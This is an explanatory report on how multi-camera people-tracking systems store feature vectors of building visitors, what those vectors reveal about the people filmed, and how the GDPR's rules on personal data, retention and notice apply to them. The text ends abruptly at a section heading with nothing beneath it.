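# Storing people-tracking data from building cameras: data protection rules on retention, consent and notice

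## How cameras in buildings produce and store records of people

Multi-camera people tracking is the use of software to follow individual people through a building as they pass from one surveillance camera to the next. Shops, offices, stations and hospitals use it, often with cameras they first bought for security. The software does not need a person's name, and many designs do not need a face either. It turns each sighting of a person into a list of numbers describing how that person looks, called a feature vector or embedding, and treats two sightings as the same person when their lists are similar enough. Engineers call this matching across cameras or times person re-identification. Nguyen, Stoykova and Arazo (2025) point out in *Emergent AI Surveillance* that privacy writers use "re-identification" to mean linking supposedly anonymous data back to a person. De-anonymisation is a less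 confusing word for this second meaning.

Almost every step in tracking people with building cameras can save data to disk. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs what may be kept. Without knowing how a system turns a visitor's coat and build into a list of 512 numbers, it is hard to say how long a shop may keep that list or what it must tell the visitor.

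For example, an imaginary shopping centre has 40 cameras, opens for 12 hours a day and receives 10,000 visitors a day. If the system records 8 separate sightings of each visitor, it records 80,000 sightings a day, which is 2,000 per camera, or a little under two per second across the building.

### From camera image to track

First, a neural network detects people in the video frames. It outputs a rectangle, called a bounding box, around everything it classifies as a person, along with a confidence score. It need not process every frame. *On-the-Fly Homographies Calibration for Multi-Camera Tracking* (Voihanski, Sinai and Bobrovsky, 2026) describes a tracker for large shops that runs at five frames a second.

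A tracking program then links the boxes within one camera's view. It uses a person's recent positions to predict where they will be in the next frame, and picks the box that fits best. The result is a tracklet, one unbroken sighting of one person by one camera. A pillar or a crowd can end a tracklet early. By default, NVIDIA's multi-camera software starts a new tracklet when a person has been missing for more than six seconds.

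Next the software cuts the person out of the frame and passes the crop to a second network, which outputs the feature vector. Engineers train this network to produce similar vectors for different images of the same person and dissimilar vectors for images of different people. The length of the vector varies by product. NVIDIA's analytics settings default to 256 numbers, the shopping centre uses 512, and Voihanski and colleagues use 2,560.

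Some cameras now do this work themselves. *Similarity Search* (2026), a white paper from the South Korean camera maker Hanwha Vision, describes a camera that selects the best frame of each person and sends that picture and its vector to a central server. The selection criteria include sharpness and having more than 70% of the person in view. The vector for the whole body reflects face, build, hair, gender and clothing, so the system may treat a person who changes clothes as someone else. A second vector, for the face alone, is optional. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish short-term matching, where people still look as they did a few minutes ago, from long-term matching, which is much harder because clothes and bags have changed.

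A half-minute tracklet contains many usable frames, so a designer has to choose how many vectors to keep from it. *Does Appearance Help?* (2026), a comparison of pedestrian-tracking methods, covers two options, which are keeping the most recent vectors separately or merging all vectors into a running average. The shopping centre uses a running average and stores one vector per tracklet.

The store of vectors already collected is the gallery. To find out whether a new sighting belongs to someone seen before, the software computes the cosine similarity between the new vector *a* and a stored vector *b*:

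cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. The bottom divides by the vectors' lengths, so only their direction counts. The result ranges from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, and (3, 4) and (1, 0) score 3/5, or 0.6.

Whether a similarity score of 0.6 counts as a match depends on a threshold set by the vendor or the operator. The default is 0.5 in Intel's *2-Tier Hybrid Search Implementation*, the manual for its tracking software, while NVIDIA groups vectors at 0.9. These figures are not directly comparable because each network spreads its scores differently. With any network, a lower threshold links more sightings of the same person but also more sightings of different people.

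Intel's software gives every newly detected person a new identifier. Once it has collected enough vectors (a dozen, by default), it searches the gallery for a match. If it finds one, it replaces the new identifier with the old one; otherwise the person keeps the new one. The software also stores estimates of age and gender with the vectors and filters by them before comparing, so a query for a 22-year-old woman runs only against entries with those labels.

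The last step joins tracklets from different cameras. *Recovering Origin Destination Flows from Bus CCTV* (2025) describes this step for buses in Nairobi and Kigali that have one camera over the front aisle and one at the exit door. The software computes a distance, 1 minus the cosine similarity, between every tracklet from one camera and every tracklet from the other. It picks the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance and discards any pair whose distance exceeds a set limit. Each unmatched tracklet starts a new track.

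Larger installations also compare people's positions when matching them across cameras. Voihanski and colleagues project the point where each person's feet touch the floor onto a shared site map, combine distance on the map with difference in appearance, and never merge two people who appear on the same camera at the same moment. One person's joined tracklets form a track, which is a sequence of places and times under one number. In a demonstration by NVIDIA, seven cameras filmed six people in one room, and joining reduced 34 tracking numbers to the correct six. In a busy shopping centre, which is a much harder setting, the software will sometimes record two visitors as one, or one visitor as several.

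Joining a person's tracks requires little history. NVIDIA's software keeps ten minutes of it in working memory by default. The company advises setting the limit to the longest time a person might be out of sight of all cameras or the longest time the system should follow someone, whichever is shorter. Operators who keep data longer than that do so for some other purpose.

### What ends up on disk

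The shopping centre's camera system stores roughly the following data in one day. The sizes assume video at 2 megabits per second per camera, 20 kilobytes per cropped image and 100 bytes per line of a track.

| Record | What it holds | Size per day |
|---|---|---|
| Video | Footage from all 40 cameras | 432 GB |
| Cropped images | One picture of the person per tracklet | 1.6 GB |
| Feature vectors | 80,000 vectors of 512 numbers | 164 MB |
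| Tracks | Track number, camera, start and end time of each tracklet | 8 MB |
| Counts | Visitors per camera and hour | A few kilobytes |
| Logs | Searches, alerts and errors, often with track numbers | Varies |
| Backups | Earlier copies of any of the above | Up to several times the originals |
| Vendor copies | Material sent out for hosting, support or product development | Depends on the contract |

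Few systems keep every record. In Voihanski and colleagues' system, the cameras send boxes, scores and vectors to the central tracker but no video, and the researchers call this data anonymous. However, they tested the system on recorded video from real shops, and test footage is a kind of record that operators easily forget. Rahimi Ardabili, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Policy and Technical Aspects of AI-Enabled Smart Video Surveillance*, built a public-safety system that stores no images. Its database holds a global number for each person, the time, the camera, the position in the frame and the type of action, and the system sends only statistics, such as head counts and heat maps, to the cloud. They also call their database anonymous but concede that its contents "might be reversible".

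A camera system can store records of the same person in several places. NVIDIA's *ELK*, a guide to the database behind the company's video analytics, describes separate daily files for raw detections, movements, multi-camera tracks, events and embeddings. One of Intel's search applications stores vectors in a database and the matching frames in an ordinary file system. An operator who empties one store may therefore leave records of the same person in another.

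Cropped images of people can also be used to train matching networks. Yıldız and Kasım (2024), in *ENTIRe-ID*, assembled 4.45 million images of 13,540 people from 37 publicly accessible internet cameras so that others could train better networks. A vendor with access to its customers' cropped images could also use them for training.

Storage cost puts almost no limit on how long an operator can keep the vectors. A vector of 512 numbers at four bytes each takes 2,048 bytes. The 80,000 vectors of one day take about 164 MB, and 30 days come to 2.4 million vectors in about 4.9 GB. A full year needs some 60 GB, less than many phones hold. Vectors of 2,560 numbers would take five times as much space. If the centre instead kept a 512-number vector for every frame, at five frames a second and 30 seconds per tracklet, a month would take about 740 GB, which still fits on one hard disk. The video for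 the same month would fill 13 TB, so an operator has a financial reason to overwrite video but hardly any to delete vectors.

Some products delete data early, for engineering reasons rather than because of how long a shop needs it. NVIDIA's default is four hours, to save disk space on development machines, and the company tells customers with enough storage that they can extend it. Intel's default is 24 hours, to keep the gallery from growing too large under load. Setting the value to 0 turns deletion off, and an expired vector remains searchable until the next purge removes it.

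### What operators want the records for

The most common commercial use is probably counting. A sensor over a door counts a smoker who steps out and comes back as two visitors, and person re-identification corrects this. FootfallCam's *Technology of the Week*, a blog post from a maker of people counters, lists three uses, which are discounting people who leave and return within, say, 15 minutes, timing visits from entrance to exit, and removing staff from the figures. The company says it stores none of the captured information. That can only be true of lasting storage, because a system must keep something about the first sighting to recognise a returning visitor. A counting system needs vectors for minutes or hours, and only totals after that.

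Systems that analyse routes, queues and shelf visits keep more data. Morales, Zanlungo and Woollard (2026), in *Analyzing the Shopping Journey*, tracked customers in two convenience stores with ceiling cameras, recording position and body orientation ten times a second. In the first store, the software counted a shelf visit when someone stood almost still, facing a shelf within about 1.2 metres, for at least two seconds. Across 8,138 trajectories there and 15,129 in the second store, customers made between two and three such visits per trip. For 473 trajectories, the researchers also matched the path to the till record to find the share of visits to each shelf that ended in a purchase. This matching links a path to a set of purchases, and if the customer paid by card or showed a loyalty card, the shop may be able to link the path to a name. Transport operators and hospitals use similar records,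 and NVIDIA's *AI-Powered Multi-Camera Tracking* mentions congestion in transit hubs and patient monitoring.

Guards investigate theft and other incidents by searching stored records. A guard clicks on a picture of a suspect, and the software ranks everyone in the gallery by similarity and shows where and when each one appeared. Hanwha Vision's search can cover every camera the user is allowed to access and the whole period for which the system holds data. A gallery that covers a longer period is more useful for this purpose, so security departments tend to ask for the longest storage. Live safety alerts, such as those Rahimi Ardabili and colleagues describe for weapons, abandoned objects and sudden crowds, depend mainly on what is happening now.

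NVIDIA also presents multi-camera tracking as a way to secure self-checkouts and as the basis for cashierless shops. A cashierless shop charges people for what they carry out, so it must link each track to a payment account from the start.

### The GDPR in outline

The GDPR aims to protect people with regard to their personal data and to let those data move freely within the Union, according to Article 1 of the European Union's *GDPR recitals and articles* (2017). Personal data means information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The regulation does not cover anonymous data, from which nobody relevant can identify a person by means reasonably likely to be used. Pseudonymous data lack a direct identifier such as a name, but they remain personal data for anyone with additional information that ties them to a person. Whether a gallery of feature vectors is anonymous depends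 on this legal test, even if a vendor calls it anonymous.

The controller is the party that decides why and how to process personal data. In the example, it is the company that runs the shopping centre. A processor, such as a cloud host, handles the data on the controller's behalf. These roles depend on what each party does, so a vendor that uses the centre's cropped images to train its own products becomes a controller for that use, because it is deciding the purpose itself.

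Every controller needs at least one of the six legal bases in Article 6: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interests. The last permits necessary processing unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh the controller's. Under the storage limitation principle in Article 5, a controller may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purposes require, even if keeping it longer would cost little.

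Article 9 forbids processing special category data unless a listed exception applies. These data include data on health and religion, and biometric data when processed to identify someone uniquely. Biometric data are personal data that are produced by technical processing of bodily or behavioural traits and that allow or confirm a person's unique identification. Facial templates, the stored features that a face recognition system compares, are the standard example. It is less clear whether vectors computed from a clothed body count as biometric data.

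The General Data Protection Regulation still applies when the servers or the vendor are outside the European Union. Article 3 covers controllers and processors established in the Union, wherever the processing takes place, and those outside the Union that monitor the behaviour of people inside it (European Union, 2016).

Three kinds of body interpret the GDPR. Each member state has at least one independent data protection authority, which hears complaints, inspects operators, and can fine them or order them to stop. The heads of these authorities sit on the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which publishes guidelines and settles disputes between authorities over cross-border cases. Its guidelines do not bind courts, but a controller who departs from them should expect to have to justify this to the regulator. The Court of Justice of the European Union makes the final decision on what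 the regulation means, usually when a national court refers a question to it.

The EU's data protection rules may change. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the governments of the member states, announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its position on amending these and other digital rules. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council wants to keep the present definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. The Council will next negotiate with the European Parliament, and the current wording applies until those negotiations produce a law.

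## What stored feature vectors reveal about a person

An entry in the shopping centre's gallery consists of 512 numbers, a camera number and a time. People can't recognise a visitor from the 512 numbers, but software may be able to use them to find the same visitor in other footage, work out traits such as gender or build, or reconstruct a picture. The legal status of the gallery depends largely on how well software can do these three things. Researchers have measured this, mostly on public collections of test images.

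### How researchers score a match

Most studies report mean average precision (mAP). A test begins with one picture of a person, the query, and the software ranks every picture in a gallery by its similarity to the query. Delécluse, Wannous and Guimas (2026), in *ICPR 2026 Competition on Privacy-Preserving Person Re-Identification*, define the average precision of one query as

AP = (1/*G*) × Σ *P*(*k*) × rel(*k*)

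Here *G* is the number of gallery pictures that show the person, rel(*k*) is 1 if the picture at rank *k* shows that person and 0 otherwise, and *P*(*k*) is the share of correct pictures among the first *k*. The sum runs over the whole ranking, and mAP is the mean of the average precision over all queries. Suppose a gallery holds three pictures of a visitor and the software ranks them 1, 3 and 6. The precision at those ranks is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, so the average precision is 0.72, or 72%.

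Many studies also report rank-1 accuracy, the share of queries for which the top result is correct. Rank-1 accuracy matters to a guard who needs one more sighting of a suspect, while reconstructing whole routes requires a high mAP. Both scores tend to fall as a gallery grows, because more strangers can outrank the right person. Scores from different galleries are therefore not directly comparable, and neither score is the probability that a particular match is correct.

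### Models that trained on no people

Nguyen and colleagues studied object search for police work, in which an investigator marks a car or a bag in one frame and the software finds it in the rest of the footage. They tested whether such software can also find people without being trained to. They built two training sets of about 93,000 images each from YouTube-VIS, a collection of video clips with labelled objects in 40 categories. One set contained 1,792 different people and the other contained none. They trained four types of neural network on each set and searched for people in clips not used in training.

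Removing people from the training set made little difference. CLIP, a widely used image network, reached a mean average precision (mAP) of 86.8% without them and 88.7% with them. On CUHK03, a collection of low-resolution pictures from campus cameras, its scores were 33.8% without them and 34.7% with them. On Market-1501, which comes from six cameras in front of a campus supermarket, they were 23.5% and 26.3%.

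CLIP had already learned from pictures on the web, many of which show people, and this earlier training probably explains part of the ability but not all of it. When trained from scratch, the same network still scored 78.4% on YouTube-VIS without people and 79.7% with them, but only 19.6% on CUHK03.

The high YouTube-VIS figures overstate what such a model could do in a building, because a query and its correct matches come from the same short clip, where clothes and lighting barely change, and the researchers cut each person out with ready-made outlines. Purpose-built software is far better on surveillance pictures. The model in *Thinking Before Matching* (2026) reaches 92.5% mAP on Market-1501, about four times the score of the model that was not built for this task. Still, a vendor's assurance that its model never trained on people does not show that the model cannot single people out.

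Much of the matching relies on what people wear and carry. When Nguyen and colleagues cut the CUHK03 pictures down to the upper clothing alone, the ordinary model still scored 25.6%. It scored 18.5% with only bags and 13.0% with a small crop from the middle of the picture. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that the law treats such matching as biometric, partly because it relies on unstable features like these.

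### Two safeguards and their gaps

Nguyen and colleagues tested two ways to prevent searches for people in stored vectors. One, index exclusion, leaves people out of the searchable store. A detector labels each object, and the system discards the vector of anything labelled "person". If the detector misses a person, no vector enters the store either. If it mistakes a person for another object, the person's vector stays in the store. If it mistakes an object for a person, searches can't find that object.

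The other safeguard, a confusion loss, changes the training. It adds a penalty whenever two pictures of people receive vectors that are too similar:

*L* = (1/γ) × log(1 + Σ exp(γ(*s* − *m*)))

The sum covers pairs of pictures of people whose cosine similarity *s* exceeds a margin *m*, and γ sets how strongly the penalty concentrates on the most similar pairs. The network learns to spread pictures of people apart, including pictures of the same person, while still grouping pictures of the same car or dog.

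| Safeguard | People, YouTube-VIS | Other objects, YouTube-VIS | People, CUHK03 | People, Market-1501 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | 89.9% | 33.8% | 23.5% |
| Index exclusion | 4.4% | 89.0% | 0.9% | 3.7% |
| Confusion loss | 10.6% | 82.8% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Both | 1.7% | 82.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

All figures are mAP. Together the safeguards nearly eliminate person matching, at a cost of about eight percentage points for other objects.

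This protection is weaker for partial images. On CUHK03, the model with the confusion loss scored 0.6% on whole people, but 3.0% on upper clothing, 4.1% on bags and 6.1% on the central crop. These scores are all low, but the score for the crop is about ten times the score for whole people. Excluding people from the index would probably not close this gap in a system that stores bags as separate objects.

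Protection may also be unequal. If a detector mislabels people from some groups more often than others, more of their vectors stay in the index. Studies of pedestrian detection have found differences by skin tone, age and gender. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure whether their own safeguards show such differences, and they say that data for realistic surveillance footage are lacking. They also suggest that the confusion loss could miss religious or cultural garments that are rare in the training data.

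The shopping centre cannot use either safeguard in its tracking system, because the system's purpose is to match people. It could use them in software that looks for lost property or trolleys, where the ability to match people is an unwanted side effect.

### Hiding the face

Footage with blurred faces can still be used to match people, though operators often regard it as harmless. In *How important are faces for person re-identification?*, Dietlmeier, Antony and colleagues (2020) blurred the faces in five image collections, including one from six indoor cameras at an airport in Cleveland, and ran six matching models on them. Average mAP (mean average precision) fell from 58.07% to 56.68%, then recovered to 57.44% after the models were retrained on blurred pictures. Replacing the face with a black rectangle worked about as well as blurring it. The face detector missed roughly a tenth of the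 faces in some collections, but the few that stayed visible cannot explain much of why the drop was so small.

The face matters more for identifying people once they change clothes. Metz, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification*, trained four networks on 1.9 million images of 4,788 people and tested them on people who had changed clothes. Covering the face lowered accuracy for every network on most measures. The networks could also recognise people from cropped faces to some extent, although they had not been trained specifically on faces. A vector for the whole body may therefore contain some facial information even if the product has no face recognition module. How much it contains depends on the cameras. Metz and colleagues' software found no face in about 97% of the pictures from one outdoor surveillance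 network.

Some ceiling sensors record only depth, the distance to each point below them, so they don't capture faces or colours. Delécluse and colleagues ran a contest in which 86 people walked under four overhead cameras. The best entry scored 99.4% mean average precision (mAP) at matching people from depth alone, and the median entry scored 49.8%. When the task was to match colour images with depth records, the best entry scored 99.9% and the median 23.3%. The test was small, and each passage lasted about 15 seconds. The organisers call depth "privacy-enhancing, but not automatically privacy-guaranteeing", because someone who also has colour footage may be able to link the two.

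### What else a body vector contains

A vector meant only for matching also contains other information. Metz and colleagues trained a simple classifier, logistic regression, to predict gender from the vectors of half the people in their test collections, and it worked on the other half. Similar classifiers could tell whether a person had walked towards the camera or across its view, and which collection a picture came from. The networks that identified people best also tended to retain more of this information.

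*A Quantitative Evaluation of the Expressivity of BMI, Pose and Gender* (Pal, Huang and Chellappa, 2025) used a second neural network to estimate how much the feature vectors from three person-matching models reveal about different attributes. The vectors revealed more about body mass index than about the vertical angle of view, gender or the horizontal angle of view. An operator that stores such vectors may therefore hold data from which someone could estimate a person's weight, even if the operator never asks for it.

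Clothing colour may be the largest component of a feature vector. *Questioning the Effectiveness of Person Re-Identification Datasets* (Wrobel, 2026) describes a University of Hamburg project that examined networks trained on the standard datasets. Clothing colour was far easier to read from their vectors than identity, and different people in the same colour produced three to five times as many false matches. In a shopping centre, the software could merge sightings of different uniformed staff, or of football supporters in a group, into one track.

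The Hamburg project also compared these networks with general image networks across eight architectures and three pedestrian-tracking benchmarks, and found that the specialised training did not improve tracking. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that general image features can already match people to some degree. Specialised models do score highly on Market-1501, but that benchmark involves picking a person out of thousands of stored pictures, which is harder than following someone from frame to frame. A general network may be good enough for tracking.

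### After a change of clothes

*CHIRLA* (2025) notes that most older collections show people over a short period in one outfit. Newer ones include changes of clothes, and *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* (2026) describes three that researchers use often. PRCC has 221 people on three cameras, each in two outfits. LTCC has 152 people in up to 14 outfits, and DeepChange has 1,121 people filmed by a real surveillance system of 17 outdoor cameras. In *MINER* (2026), Nir, Strugo and Shamir trained a network to give similar vectors to the same person in different outfits and dissimilar vectors to different people who look alike.

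| Collection | Clothes | Rank-1 accuracy | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRCC | Same | 100.0% | 99.4% |
| PRCC | Changed | 74.5% | 70.0% |
| LTCC | Same or changed | 93.8% | 67.7% |
| LTCC | Changed | 60.2% | 34.4% |
| DeepChange | Same or changed | 66.8% | 27.7% |

A change of clothes makes matching much harder but not impossible, and newer methods handle it better. A 2022 method in the same comparison reached only 55.2% rank-1 accuracy on PRCC with changed clothes. Metz and colleagues' best network, which learned from nine collections at once, reached a higher mAP on DeepChange, 43.3%, though the two teams may have set up their tests differently.

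The gap between the two DeepChange scores means that the software usually puts a correct picture first but misses many of the others. In an investigation, a guard who finds one correct picture can use it as the next query, and if the suspect wears different clothes in it, the new search covers a second outfit.

The PRCC result comes from a gallery of only 71 people. A search across several days of the shopping centre's gallery involves far more strangers who could be mistaken for the right person.

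Gait, the way a person walks, is a more lasting identifier than clothing, though illness or a heavy load can alter it. Shen, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Gait Recognition*, report 98.3% rank-1 accuracy on a laboratory dataset of more than 10,000 people and over 70% on an outdoor dataset of more than 20,000. Recognising gait requires a sequence of frames. The centre's vectors average the appearance in separate frames, so they contain little or no information about gait. The stored video does contain it, as would a database of body outlines or joint positions over time.

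### From a vector back to a picture

Someone with a stolen gallery may try to turn the vectors back into pictures, an attack called inversion. The research on faces is the most advanced. *Assessing Privacy Risks from Feature Vector Reconstruction Attacks* (2022) describes an attacker who has a vector and can run pictures through the network that made it, but can't see inside the network. The attacker reconstructs a face whose vector is close to the stolen one, then submits that face to a commercial face recognition service to find a name.

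According to *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (2025), earlier attacks on unprotected face vectors could, more than 90% of the time, reconstruct a face that passed the system's own identity check. Protective processing helps only partly, since attackers could still re-identify at least 30% of users in protected systems that remained at least 80% accurate.

Hashing protects passwords but does not work for feature vectors. A website can store a scrambled version of a password because the user types exactly the same password each time. Two pictures of one face never give exactly the same vector, so the system must keep the raw vectors for comparison, as *ID2image* (2023) explains. The same reasoning applies to body vectors. *DiffMI* (2025) adds that companies often store face vectors unencrypted because they consider them non-sensitive, and that a person cannot change their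 face after a leak as they would a password.

There is less evidence for body vectors. *CityGuard* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) lists inversion among the threats to person re-identification systems. Its defence limits the size of each vector and adds random noise before release, which reduces accuracy somewhat. A picture reconstructed from a body vector would probably show clothes, colours and build more clearly than the face. The optional face vectors that some camera systems store carry a much greater risk.

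An attacker can often trace a visitor without reconstructing anything from the stored vectors. Anyone with the gallery, the network and a photograph of the visitor from the day of the visit can compute the photograph's vector and search for the nearest matches, which give the places and times. A written description may also help. In *Following the Clues*, Aufschläger, Shoeb and colleagues (2025) used a vision-language model, which processes both pictures and text, to list each person's describable features. Adding these lists to the image data improved matching when they trained on one collection and tested on another.

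### How long a vector stays useful

A body vector works very well for finding a person while they wear the same clothes, which for most visitors means hours and rarely more than the day. After that, a search gives a list of candidates, not a reliable answer. Staff in uniform and people who wear the same coat all winter remain easier to find for longer. If the vector captures body shape well, or if the operator also stores gait data, the data could stay useful for weeks or months. A face vector can stay useful for years.

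A growing gallery also makes searches less precise. Suppose the software wrongly accepts one stranger's vector in every 10,000. A search of the shopping centre's 80,000 vectors from one day would return about 8 wrong tracklets along with the visitor's own 8. A search of 30 days would return about 240 wrong ones. Limiting the search to certain cameras or hours reduces the number of wrong matches, so a guard who knows roughly when a person came can still get useful results from an old gallery.

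Old vectors can become more useful after they are stored. Metz and colleagues removed the directions along which a set of vectors varied most, which tend to reflect things that many people share. The method needed only the vectors and a label for each person in the gallery, with no new training or images. On DeepChange, it raised the rank-1 accuracy of some networks by nearly 90% in relative terms. Old vectors become less useful when an operator switches to a different network, because vectors from two networks are not comparable. An operator that has kept the cropped images can compute new vectors from them, so the images are the more lasting record.

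All the accuracy figures above come from benchmarks. YouTube-VIS consists of web videos, and researchers staged the PRCC recordings and the depth contest. The Market-1501, CUHK03, airport and DeepChange pictures come from real cameras, but researchers cropped and labelled them before testing. In the standard test, the gallery always contains at least one correct picture for each query. In a shop, many visitors have never been there before, so the software must also detect when no match exists. Its accuracy there depends on the building's cameras, lighting and crowds, and the operator can measure it only by testing the system on site.

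## Deciding whether the tracking records are personal data

The GDPR applies to the shopping centre's vectors and tracks only if they are personal data. An incorrect record can still qualify. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice read "any information" in the definition to cover opinions as well as facts. Zwenne, a law professor at Leiden, adds in the lecture slides *Het begrip «persoonsgegevens» en het belang van Enschede* (2024) that this includes incorrect information. A track that mistakenly joins two visitors can therefore be personal data about both.

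The most detailed current guidance is the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, which the Board adopted for public consultation on 7 July 2026 and may still revise. It splits the definition of personal data into two questions: whether the information relates to a person, and whether that person is identified or identifiable. If the answer to either is no, the data are anonymous.

Information can relate to a person through its content, its purpose or its effect. A visitor's track, like a picture of the visitor, relates to them by content because it describes where they went and when. Information about a thing relates to a person by purpose when someone uses it to judge or influence that person, such as when a car's service record is used to assess the mechanic. Information relates to a person by effect when it could lead to different treatment of them, even if nobody collected it for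 that reason. The EDPB gives the example of taxi locations, which a company collects to plan routes but which also show when drivers take breaks. By the same reasoning, a shopping centre that tracks only its cleaning carts holds data relating to its cleaners.

In the EDPB's view, information can relate to a person even if the link appears only after further processing, such as comparing two vectors.

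### Identifying someone without a name

The EDPB defines identifying a person as distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that they can be treated differently. A name is only one way to do this. In one example from the guidelines, someone watches live camera footage of a street where many people wear black suits and many are walking dogs. Neither feature is enough to identify anyone, but only one person has both, so the combination identifies that person within the street.

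A few features can narrow down a crowd quickly. If each of the shopping centre's 10,000 visitors stays for an hour, about 830 are inside at any moment. Suppose one visitor in 20 has a pushchair, one in 100 wears a yellow coat, and the two features are unrelated. About 42 people then have pushchairs and about 8 wear yellow coats, but the expected number with both is only 0.4, so a person with both is probably the only one in the building. A vector usually captures many more than two features.

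Another example in the guidelines concerns browser fingerprints, which are combinations of settings such as browser, operating system, screen resolution and time zone. Several websites send the same advertising company the pages each person visited and a pseudonym computed from the fingerprint of that person's device, but no names, IP addresses or e-mail addresses. The company never deals with these people directly, but it uses the pseudonyms to link their visits across websites, build profiles and choose adverts. The EDPB concludes that the people are identifiable to both the websites and the advertising company.

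A track number links sightings of the same person in a building in the same way. The cameras correspond to the websites, the feature vector to the fingerprint, and the track number to the pseudonym. If the software gives a visitor the number 48,213 at the entrance and recognises them outside a shoe shop four cameras later, it has distinguished them from everyone else in the building. The centre can then treat that visitor differently, for example by sending a guard after them. The definition requires only that different treatment is possible, so it still applies if the centre uses the numbers only for counting.

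Zwenne disagrees that distinguishing someone is enough to make data about them personal. He relies on *Breyer* (2016), a case about a website that stored its visitors' IP addresses. The Court of Justice held that an address was personal data for the website's operator if the operator had legal means of identifying the visitor with information from the internet provider. Zwenne infers that an IP address alone is not personal data but may become so when combined with other information. He also quotes a 2013 letter in which the Dutch government told parliament that there was no support for adding categories such as "singling out" to the definition of personal data.

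The argument from *Breyer* has some force, because if telling visitors apart were enough, the Court would hardly have needed to ask whether the website operator could identify them through the internet provider. But recital 26 in the GDPR's preamble gives singling out as an example of a means of identifying someone. The EDPB's definition requires not only telling records apart but also being able to treat the person differently. That second condition fits a visitor who is still in the building better than a month-old vector from someone who may never return.

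### Routes from a track to a name

This disagreement makes no difference for many camera systems, because the operator also has a way to find a face or a name. The law counts the means of identification that someone is reasonably likely to use, including help from third parties. The Court of Justice excludes means that the law prohibits, that are impossible in practice, or that would take disproportionate time, cost and labour, if the likelihood of identification is insignificant as a result.

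In the shopping centre, a guard can use the camera and time recorded in a track to find the video and look at the person. A till record may lead to a name, and if the track ends in the car park, so may a number plate, at least with police help. In a 2023 case involving the truck maker Scania, the Court of Justice treated a vehicle identification number as personal data for anyone who can reasonably use it to identify the vehicle's owner. As Zwenne notes, this depends on access to the registration details.

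Staff are easier to identify than visitors, because the centre knows who was on shift and a system that removes staff from visitor counts has to recognise them. Their records are personal data even on Zwenne's narrower reading. The EDPB advises controllers to treat a dataset that mixes personal and anonymous records as containing personal data, so the GDPR applies to the whole of a gallery that includes staff.

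The EDPB warns operators against relying on a lack of motivation to identify people, because motives are hard to prove and can change, and because people also identify others by accident or under outside pressure. A contract clause forbidding identification can support technical measures but cannot replace them. A legal ban counts for more, since people generally follow the law, unless there is evidence of a concrete risk, such as weak enforcement or earlier breaches. The assessment may also need to consider rogue employees and criminals, depending on who could get hold of the data.

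### The same data in different hands

The same tracking records can be personal data for one holder but not for another. The leading case is *EDPS v SRB*, which the Court of Justice of the EU decided on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU's authority for failing banks, had handled the collapse of Banco Popular in Spain. According to the *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the SRB then had to decide whether the bank's former shareholders and creditors should receive compensation. It invited their comments, replaced the commenters' names with codes, and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB should have told the commenters about Deloitte. The SRB replied that the comments were anonymous for Deloitte, so it had not passed on personal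 data.

In 2023 the General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, annulled the EDPS's decision because the EDPS had not examined whether Deloitte had lawful and practicable means of finding out who wrote the comments. The Court of Justice set this judgment aside. It accepted that coded data are not personal for everyone in all cases, and Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data* notes that the answer depends on circumstances such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. However, the duty to tell people who will receive their data applies when the controller collects the data, so the Court assessed this duty from the SRB's perspective alone. The comments were personal data for the SRB at that time, so it had to name Deloitte as a recipient, whether or not Deloitte could identify who wrote them.

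When a company processes data on a controller's behalf, the EDPB assesses whether the data are personal from the controller's perspective, since controllers could otherwise avoid the GDPR by outsourcing. If a retailer sends customer records to an agency for analysis, the records are personal data for the agency because the retailer can identify the customers, even if the agency cannot. If a hospital sends coded patient records to an independent research institute that decides for itself how to use them, whether the records are personal data for the institute depends on the institute's own means of identifying the patients.

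In the example of the shopping centre, three holders have copies of the same vectors:

- **The shopping centre**, as controller, has the cameras, the matching software and the video, so the vectors are personal data for it.
- **The analytics vendor as processor** hosts the gallery and produces reports for the centre. Suppose it has no access to video, tills or staff rotas and could not identify anyone by itself. The vectors are still personal data for the vendor, because the centre can identify people. The vendor must follow the centre's instructions, protect the data and report breaches to the centre.
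- **The vendor training its own model** acts as a controller, provided that the copied data are personal from its own perspective.

The last case depends on what the vendor copies. Cropped images show people, often including their faces, so it would be hard to argue that they are anonymous. The same is true of vectors copied with their camera numbers and times if the vendor's support staff can log in to the centre's live system, because they could then match a vector to the person on screen. If the vendor lacks the skill to do this but could easily hire someone who has it, the vectors would still be hard to treat as anonymous, as the EDPB points out in a similar example.

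The vendor has a better argument that the vectors are not personal data if it keeps only the vectors, without places or times, and has no access to any customer's footage. Someone with the network and a photograph of a person could still find a matching vector, but would learn little more than that the person was somewhere in the training data. If the vendor is reasonably likely to pass the vectors to someone who may be able to identify people, the EDPB treats the vectors as personal data for the vendor too.

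Even if the vectors became anonymous in the vendor's hands, copying them would still involve personal data, because the vendor takes them from a gallery that it holds as the centre's processor. If the centre agrees to the copying, it needs a legal basis for sharing the data. It would also have to tell visitors about the vendor, by the reasoning in *EDPS v SRB*.

### Vendors' claims that vectors are not personal data

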